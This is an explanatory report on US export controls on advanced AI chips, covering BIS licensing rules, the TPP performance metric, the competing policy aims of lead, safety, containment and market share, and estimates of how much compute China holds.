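# Export controls on AI: strategic competition, safety, and enforcement across countries

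## How does an export control on AI work?

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, chemicals, encryption and fast computers. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the chips used to train and run AI models and to more of the machines used to make those chips, with China as the main target. In January 2025 it also issued a control on some AI models, but never enforced it. The Netherlands, Japan and other countries have their own export controls, but the American ones have the widest reach, applying even to factories in Taiwan and data centres in Malaysia. Most of the debate about AI export controls is about the American ones.

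The US government's power to control AI exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations, issues licences and pursues violators. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes Commerce as solely responsible for enforcing the Act and the regulations. BIS can also make rules quickly. Most US agencies must publish a draft and take public comment before a rule takes effect, but the Act exempts BIS from that step. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relied on the exemption and took effect the day it was published. In November 2026, exporters had about three days to absorb a new 132-page rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

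### What, where and who

To determine whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter has to know what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and for what.

The Commerce Control List specifies which items are controlled. Each entry has a five-character code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components (B would mean production equipment, D software, E technology), while the final digits identify the specific entry. Computers and circuit boards that contain such chips have a separate entry, 4A090. The chips are also built into goods that were already listed for other reasons, such as equipment with encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added a ".z" paragraph to nine entries, so that the chips remain controlled when they are part of other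 listed goods.

Software and technology also count as items, but services did not. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that the regulations did not cover a company selling computing time, because it ships nothing to its customer. Chinese companies could therefore use chips they could not buy by renting them abroad, until BIS acted against the practice in November 2026.

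To answer the second question, BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A holds allies and partners, in several overlapping lists. Group D holds countries of concern, divided by type of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. D:5 matters most for AI. It contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. Macau is not in the group, so BIS repeatedly has to name it separately in its rules. The first chip controls concerned China. A year later, BIS extended them to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, 43 countries in all, because goods were reaching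 China through other countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The third question is the hardest for an exporter to answer because it concerns other people's ownership and intentions. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutes and individuals to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence, and a separate list of military end users. In September 2025 it extended both lists to any company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, as Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains. It suspended the extension that November as part of a trade truce with China.

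Advanced chips are subject to a further test based on where the buyer is headquartered, which applies even to companies that are not named on any list. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to sell these chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies wherever the company takes delivery, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm. Some exporters wondered whether this requirement had lapsed in 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived scheme for licensing chips worldwide. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the questions that BIS received, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in force throughout.

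An item's intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips and also certain items bound for a "supercomputer" in China. Such a control depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know. An exporter may not ignore a red flag, such as a customer that refuses to say who owns it, and must resolve the doubt before shipping.

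If a licence is required, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can give their views. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of case. Officials generally grant a licence under a presumption of approval, refuse it under a presumption of denial unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and start with no presumption under case-by-case review. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, and its officials estimated that companies would file 100 more applications a year as a result. Firms are more willing to apply when they do not expect refusal, so a presumption of denial restricts exports partly by discouraging applications.

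Licences can also carry conditions. For the H200, the applicant must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. Licence exceptions let an exporter who meets the stated terms ship without a licence, though some require the exporter to notify BIS first.

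### How American law follows goods abroad

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so an American law that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. Four legal mechanisms extend the American rules beyond the country's borders. Lawyers call such rules extraterritorial because they apply one country's law to conduct in another.

The simplest of these controls is the one on re-export. An item that was subject to American rules when it left the United States remains subject to them, so anyone who sends it on from Singapore to China needs a licence, just as the original exporter would have. The same rule applies to transfers between two parties within one foreign country. Re-exports sometimes face a stricter policy than direct exports. The case-by-case review of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, so an application to send an H200 chip to China from a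 warehouse in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

Sharing technology within a country can count as a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer who lacks permanent residence, the law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's own country, so the company may need a licence even if the disclosure happens in its own office.

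American law can also cover a foreign product that contains American parts. Under the de minimis rule, it covers the whole product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the product's value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. For some items, BIS counts any amount of controlled American content. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 control on data centres works this way, so a covered American chip stays covered inside a foreign server.

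The foreign direct product rule goes furthest, because it can cover an item with no American content. Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI processor and orders it from a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in Taiwan. The chip has no American parts, so it isn't controlled under the de minimis rule, which counts American content. But the foundry etched and inspected the chip with machines from American toolmakers. The foundry needs a licence from the American government to deliver the chip if it meets two conditions. The chip must be the "direct product" of American technology or software, or of a plant with a major component that is itself such a product, and the chip and its buyer must also fit the descriptions in the rule.

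In October 2023, BIS put 13 Chinese chip-design entities on the Entity List with a footnote that invoked the rule, so foundries making chips for them had to obtain a licence before handing the chips over (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). BIS later wrote a version of the rule for AI models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the "plant" in this version was one with controlled chips or computers as a major component, so a model trained abroad on American hardware could fall under American law. That version is no longer in effect, but the one for advanced chips remains, with worldwide scope.

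The foreign direct product rule can cover chips made abroad because advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools. If a foundry could do without those tools, the rule would not apply to its chips.

### Why chips

AI needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power (compute). The first three move easily between countries. No one can take back a published method, and a trained model is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. Compute comes from chips, which are physical goods and harder to move. A developer of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, needs tens of thousands of chips, and they all come through a supply chain in which very few companies carry out some of the stages.

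The supply chain for AI chips begins with design. Nvidia, an American company, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calls Nvidia's chips by far the most widely used for AI work. Chip designers use specialised software, most of it American. Nvidia owns no leading-edge factory, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC manufactures them with a process tailored to Nvidia's products, on pieces of silicon close to the largest that the printing equipment can handle. The processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the best of this memory. Another company may then package the parts together.

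Foundries depend on equipment made by other companies. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects a chip's layers.

According to SIA (2024), the trade association of the American chip industry, US firms made nearly half of world sales of chips and chipmaking equipment in the early 2020s, and a higher share of critical design tools. Washington can therefore block a great deal, but not everything on its own, because a Dutch or Japanese machine or a Korean memory chip may reach China without an American exporter in the deal. The controls also restrict sales to China, which is a major market for American firms. In comments on the equipment rules, SIA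 (2024) said China accounted for 31 percent of global chip sales and 35 percent of American firms' chip sales in 2022, and was the largest market for chipmaking equipment. SIA's members want to keep that market, and the association argued that lost revenue would reduce research in the United States.

The two kinds of hardware control depend on each other. If the United States blocked only finished chips, Chinese designers could order substitutes from Chinese foundries, which could buy the machines to make them. China could keep importing Nvidia's products if only the machines were blocked. The Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore usually issued chip and equipment rules together, as in October 2023, when it released *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) alongside the revised chip rule.

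### Measuring a chip

A control on "advanced" chips must define "advanced", and regulators have revised their definitions for decades. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a count of millions of theoretical operations per second with a weighted count in trillions. The change followed an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their lists of dual-use goods. For AI chips, BIS devised its own measure, total processing performance (TPP).

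The definition stands in entry 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints in corrected form:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations; data sheets that quote operations per second have usually included this doubling already. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the inputs. Many chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a maker from raising or lowering a chip's TPP just by switching formats.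 The regulation gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Either way, its TPP is 4,800, which is also the main threshold. If the formats give different results, the highest counts.

Some chips can skip part of the work when many of the numbers are zero, and makers often advertise the doubled speed that this "sparsity" allows. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, which is the chip's speed without this shortcut.

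Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, or 3.3 times the threshold. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, and its TPP is the same because TPP ignores memory. The H20, which Nvidia made mainly for export, is far slower. The B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20. The H20's TPP is therefore about 15 percent of the H200's, or roughly 2,370.

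| Chip | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 0.5 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 11.7 |

A seller could easily evade a threshold on speed alone by dividing an H100 into four equal chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800. The buyer could then wire them together again. To prevent this, BIS added "performance density", which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors of modern processes). A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is also controlled if its density is at least 5.92. The H100's silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. Each piece would have the same density, so the seller would have to divide the H100 into at least ten pieces to bring each one below a TPP of 1,600.

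Below the main tier, 3A090.a, lies a second one, 3A090.b, for chips of middling power. It takes in those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, in both cases short of the main tier's 5.92. Now look at the H20 again. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under 2,400. On the same 814 square millimetres its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia had plainly read the regulation with care. (Washington required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025, by writing to the company directly.)

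The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the restricted A100 and H100 with slower connections and, in the H800's case, less speed on the high-precision arithmetic used in science. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance density, and the revised rule caught both chips. Nvidia responded again by designing the H20.

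Companies can legally design chips to a published limit, so the choice of measure decides what kind of chip China can buy. TPP measures only theoretical peak performance and leaves out the size and speed of memory, which matter a good deal for AI work. BIS has since partly accounted for this by restricting its lenient policy of January 2026 to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. A fixed limit also holds a buyer further behind with each new generation of chips, since the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data.

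A chip's designer knows its TPP, but the foundry, which only prints the pattern that a customer sends, may not, and a front company can lie about what the pattern does. Since January 2025, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations have required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip (broadly, one from the 16/14-nanometre generation or later) is a controlled 3A090.a chip unless they have acceptable evidence to the contrary. The buyer's word is not enough. An approved designer can vouch for the TPP and density, or the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. They can estimate this number from the chip's area and the manufacturing process. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the options for overcoming that presumption for designers it has not vetted.

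### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built most of these controls in steps, usually to close a gap left by the previous step. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), for instance, extended controls beyond processors to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

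| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China, with limits on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | Density replaces connection speed as a test; chip licences for 43 countries; more equipment controlled | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; new foreign direct product rules | Bureau of Industry and Security |
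| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of advanced chips and of some model weights; separate rule on foundries | Wiley Rein; Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau | Bureau of Industry and Security |
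| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that sell large amounts of compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau; AI Diffusion Rule formally rescinded | Morrison Foerster |

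## What are the controls meant to achieve?

The U.S. Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists enough purposes to justify almost any export control. Its policy section lets the government restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. More specific purposes include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, hindering terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, preserving the "qualitative military superiority of the United States", strengthening the defence industry, and protecting human rights abroad.

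Congress also limited the use of controls. Officials may use them only after fully considering the effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary. They must keep checking whether the controls damage American leadership in technology, which in Congress's view depends on American companies competing abroad. Congress thought controls worked best when several countries applied them together, and wanted unilateral controls used only to protect specific interests. A closing clause allows officials to use their powers only to further all these objectives. This is hard to do with AI chips, because refusing a sale may protect a military advantage but also shut an American company out of a market. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing these aims as a difficulty that Congress and the executive branch have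 faced for several decades.

None of the Act's purposes concerns an AI system that its own developers fail to control. The purposes do cover terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which could provide some legal basis for a control on dangerous AI, but Congress did not write them to address accidents.

When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the first AI chip controls in October 2022, its reasons all concerned what the Chinese state would do with the chips. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It added that China was using AI to watch its citizens without regard for their basic rights.

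BIS required licences for sales to every kind of buyer in China, not only the military, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. Its reason was "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. BIS argued that this policy makes it hard for a seller to tell which goods will end up in a weapons programme. The technology consultant Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, objects that every country's armed forces draw on civilian technology, and that leading American AI companies openly work with the US military. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that China is unusual, but it does less to answer the practical worry, because a seller still cannot see what happens to a chip inside a Chinese data centre.

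### As large a lead as possible

Three weeks before BIS issued the 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a wider ambition. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he told a technology summit that the United States had followed a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this no longer suited the times. He wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the technologies on which many others depend, including the best processors and memory.

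The two policies lead to very different controls over time. Suppose the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, and "a couple of generations" means two doublings. On a sliding scale, China could always buy chips a quarter as fast as the best. If the limit were instead fixed at a quarter of today's best speed, the chips China could buy would be an eighth as fast as the best after 1.43 years and a thirty-second as fast after about 4.3 years. Officials who want the largest possible lead can therefore leave the limit unchanged.

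Sullivan also suggested that controls could go beyond prevention by harming adversaries and weakening their forces over time. He called them a "new strategic asset" and pointed to the restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine, which he said had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

Triolo calls this policy the "Sullivan Doctrine". He links it to "small yard, high fence", a phrase Biden officials often used to mean strict controls on a small number of technologies. In his view, the yard was never small, because officials treated biotechnology and clean energy as national security matters along with computing. The speech only partly supports him. Sullivan named all three fields, but as priorities for a broader strategy that included research funding and visas for scientists. His examples of export controls were about chips.

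Former officials disagree about whether the controls were ever meant to preserve a US lead. Triolo reports that Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, says they were not designed to maintain American technological dominance. Wolf's view fits the older tradition of keeping particular goods out of particular weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's explicit statement that he was revising that tradition's premise.

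The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since moved partway back from seeking the largest possible lead. In January 2026, when it opened exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China to case-by-case review, it still invoked the need to maintain American "technological superiority". But it wrote that the conditions on those exports were meant to ensure that the buyer country's computing capabilities "do not exceed" the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. A government that only wants to avoid being overtaken can allow far more exports than one that wants the largest possible lead.

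The conditions fit the smaller ambition. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for users in the United States. The conditions still let China buy a chip with more than three times the processing performance at which the main control begins.

### The case from safety

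Some supporters of the controls worry more about AI itself than about who is ahead. They fear that a terrorist will use it to make a pathogen, or that developers will build a system they cannot control. Preventing such catastrophes is the core of AI safety. Chips matter for AI safety because governments can track and withhold them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* by comparing AI chips to uranium. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who also founded the organisation that hosted Sullivan's speech, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They write that the states that secured uranium in the nuclear age could enforce rules and limit the spread of the bomb, and that governments likewise restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons. They think AI chips now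 have similar strategic importance.

Under a policy called "compute security", governments would keep reliable track of where high-end chips are and stop smugglers from taking them to rogue actors, defined as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would do this by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories of chips and using security features that report a chip's location.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their model weights against theft, and to detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. These protections matter because a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A terrorist group that could never train a frontier model might therefore run a stolen one.

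Their definition of a rogue actor excludes China, which they expect to share all nations' interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists. To restrain the great powers, they rely instead on deterrence. In their account, a state that sees a rival close to dominance through AI can sabotage the rival's project, with anything from a cyberattack to a strike on its data centres, and fear of this keeps each side from trying for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

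Sullivan's doctrine of seeking the largest possible lead is hard to reconcile with that scheme, since a government should not want such a lead if it would invite attack. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want the Western world to stay at the forefront, and they expect that countries with more AI chips could outcompete others economically. Their argument about terrorists is a good reason for a government to track every advanced chip, but not, by itself, a reason to refuse chips to an established Chinese company, unless the company would let them leak.

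Another safety argument does apply to established companies. Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, executives and researchers for *The AI Export Dilemma* and found this argument among supporters of what he calls a strategy of control. They argue that two countries racing to build advanced AI already have an incentive to cut corners, and that if more countries join, each will have more rivals to fear and less room for testing and guardrails. They also argue that as long as American companies hold the lead and most of the world's compute, those companies or their regulators can take precautions as the technology grows more powerful. This second point assumes that the leader uses its lead for safety work, which no export control requires.

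The argument from numbers would keep advanced chips from other countries as well as China. Winter-Levy's strategy of control includes only close allies and leaves out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This is partly for security, because a host government could steal a model from a data centre on its soil, or seize the centre if it thought a breakthrough was near.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to adopting a safety purpose in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced. In the announcement, Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to companies and countries that accepted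 certain safety and security measures. A buyer's behavior would have mattered as well as its location. However, another official, Matthew Borman, named the use of AI in weapons and other military activities as the danger in the same announcement.

Zilan Qian has argued that Americans who count export controls as part of AI safety damage their own efforts to work with Chinese researchers on the subject. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply published on the newsletter Silicon Ranch, defends the label but concedes much of the opposing case. It notes that American researchers tend to reason that everybody wants to avoid an existential catastrophe, that the spread of advanced AI makes one more likely, and that export controls slow the spread, so everybody should support export controls. The reply accepts the premises but not the conclusion. If few people are to hold a powerful technology,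 someone has to decide who they are, and an American who thinks the answer is "the democracies" should not expect a colleague in Beijing to agree.

The Silicon Ranch writer also doubts that safety yet requires holding back Chinese frontier models, since the models of the time seemed well short of dangerous. This argument weakens as models improve. The writer proposes stopping all chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with monitoring for dangerous work. BIS instead began restricting such rentals in November 2026.

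The essay uses the word "safety" too broadly, to cover mass surveillance and other human rights abuses as well as catastrophe. By that definition, much of what BIS wrote about China in 2022 is a safety argument, so the term no longer helps distinguish one aim from the other.

### Containment, and the market

The Chinese government accepts neither the security nor the safety account of the controls. Its officials call them containment, an effort to hold back China's development with national security as the excuse. Commentators on state media make the same charge. In an opinion column for the state broadcaster CGTN two months after Sullivan's speech, Lamb (2022) discussed his remarks and criticized the American national security strategy for a "Cold War mentality".

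Sullivan's words lend this reading some support, because "as large as possible" sets no limit on the lead. BIS also defined "advanced" technology broadly. Triolo points out that its 2022 limit for processor factories was the 16/14-nanometre generation, when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. However, the 2022 rule left alone most of the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, which would be strange if the aim were to stunt the whole Chinese economy. Beijing is not alone in using the word "containment"; the Silicon Ranch writer recommends it, combined with continued engagement on safety.

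American companies have a different complaint. They say the controls may drive their customers to other suppliers. They prefer what Winter-Levy calls a strategy of diffusion, in which the United States sells its AI technology as widely and quickly as it can. The reasoning is that the first supplier into a market tends to keep it, because customers who have built their business on one company's cloud services and software find it expensive to move. Industry sources told Winter-Levy that one reason for Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati technology company, was to spread American technology in places where Chinese suppliers might otherwise establish themselves.

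Supporters of diffusion also cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow and so reduced the American share of the market. If the same happened with chips, the United States would first lose sales and later lose the ability to restrict access to chips, since buyers would have another source.

Winter-Levy notes that some of this is self-interest, long familiar in export policy. It also depends on a rival being able to supply the chips. When he wrote in December 2024, China could not make enough leading chips for its own use, so it had few to export, though he warned that this might not last.

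The US government has adopted the commercial aim while keeping the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced one of the widest controls so far and also committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

### What each aim would require

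A government with only one of these aims would write different controls depending on which aim it had. The containment column describes the policy Chinese officials believe they face.

| | Keep a lead over China | Prevent dangerous AI | Contain China | Make American technology the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted? | Companies based in China and other rival states | Anyone who might misuse or lose control of powerful AI | Chinese industry in general | As few buyers as possible |
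| Are the country's own firms bound? | No, since they are supposed to stay ahead | Yes, if their systems are equally dangerous | No | Only as sellers |
| What would end the restriction? | The rivalry ends, or the technology stops mattering | The buyer meets a safety standard, or the danger passes | China ceases to be a rival | A foreign supplier can fill the order |
| How are allies treated? | As partners who must refuse the same sales | As developers under the same standard | As recruits to a blockade | As customers |
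| How is success measured? | By the gap between American and Chinese capabilities | By fewer dangerous systems and fewer accidents | By slower Chinese growth | By share of the world market |

The differences between these aims hardly matter for some buyers. Officials with any of the first three aims would block sales to North Korea, and few sellers would contest that. Restricting a chip for any reason also requires knowing where it goes after the sale, so people with quite different motives can support the same measures against smuggling.

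The aims differ over whose conduct matters. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on data centres depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. In the same rule, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it suspected that chips were being sent on from there. Morrison Foerster report that BIS exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the US if the supplier reports the sale. Two data centres on the same street in Malaysia can therefore face different rules for the same chip. One could defend the exemption as a precaution against smuggling, since the US government can more easily punish an American company, but it does not depend on how carefully the buyer develops AI.

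The third row shows another difference. Under a safety standard, a buyer knows what it must do to get the chips. A Chinese company can do nothing to qualify under a control meant to preserve a lead, because the better it does, the stronger the reason to refuse it.

### A careful laboratory in Shanghai

A hypothetical laboratory in Shanghai builds general-purpose AI models for hospitals and businesses and has no military contracts. Before releasing a model, it tests whether the model could help someone make a weapon. It guards its model weights well and publishes its test results.

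If a laboratory wants Nvidia's B300, its application faces a presumption of denial because the chip is too fast for case-by-case review. The presumption applies however carefully the laboratory tests.

A civilian AI laboratory with good security and careful safety testing might settle for the H200, for which the exporter can now get case-by-case review. The transaction must comply with the controls on military uses and users, which a civilian business can hope to satisfy. The laboratory must also show that it protects the chips and screens anyone who uses them over a network, and good security helps there. But none of the conditions that BIS set out in January 2026 covers how a developer tests its models, so an equally secure civilian laboratory could meet them without running any safety tests. Independent experts do examine the chips before export, to confirm that they are no faster than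 the application claims.

A careless developer in Texas can buy the B300 without a licence, since nothing leaves the country. If the Shanghai researchers closed their company and started a new one in London with no Chinese parent, the headquarters test would no longer cover them, even though they would work exactly as before.

An official concerned only with safety would ask what the tests found, whether a thief could copy the weights, and whether the laboratory would stop if a model proved dangerous. If inspectors could verify good answers, the official might well approve the chips, and might approve them for a laboratory in Shanghai before one in Texas.

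That outcome isn't certain, because people who care about safety would disagree about this laboratory. Some would worry that the Chinese government could take the finished model regardless of what its makers wanted. Winter-Levy describes the same fear about data centres in the Gulf. Silicon Ranch would let the laboratory rent computing power under supervision but not own the chips. Those who want as few frontier developers as possible would refuse it however well it behaved, and to be consistent they would also have to refuse an equally careful newcomer in India or France.

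## Have the controls slowed AI in China?

The controls have very probably left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have bought. It is much harder to show that this has slowed the development of Chinese AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. But Chinese models were already behind when the controls were new, and nobody can observe how far behind they would be today without the controls.

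### China's share of the world's compute

To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Because the measure ignores memory and software, it overrates Chinese chips, whose software is less mature, and underrates the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory.

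For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public records, and found about 500 large AI systems from 2019 to early 2025. The United States had about 75 percent of the systems' total performance and China 15 percent. The researchers estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they think the split between countries is broadly representative. That is a strong assumption, because the sample depends on what owners choose to announce. A machine's location also doesn't show who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad.

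*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, uses company accounts and analysts' figures to estimate how many AI chips each maker has sold and who bought them. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

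ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count those as well. The newsletter's estimates, in H100-equivalents, are:

| How China gets the compute | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
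| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the world's stock, which it puts at 20 million H100-equivalents. Without the smuggled chips, the rented chips and the output of China's smaller designers, its count falls to about 1.2 million, or just under 6 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's 5 percent. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data for that part of the count, so the two figures are not independent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about smuggling and renting, which outsiders can barely see. ChinaTalk raised its middle estimate of smuggling in 2025 by 30 percent after news of a single case.

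A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. But its author, Nick Corvino, warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

China's share of the world's AI compute can fall while its total compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so China would have had to triple its own to keep its share. Some of the decline in China's share therefore comes from how much American companies spent, which is not an effect of export controls.

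### What Huawei can make

The effect of the controls is easiest to see in China's own chip production. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and would produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Each Ascend is also far weaker than Nvidia's chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute.

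Even 1.5 million may be too high. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for at most 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) in 2026, including those in stock. The newest Ascend chips contain two processor dies each, so that plan would yield closer to 800,000 chips.

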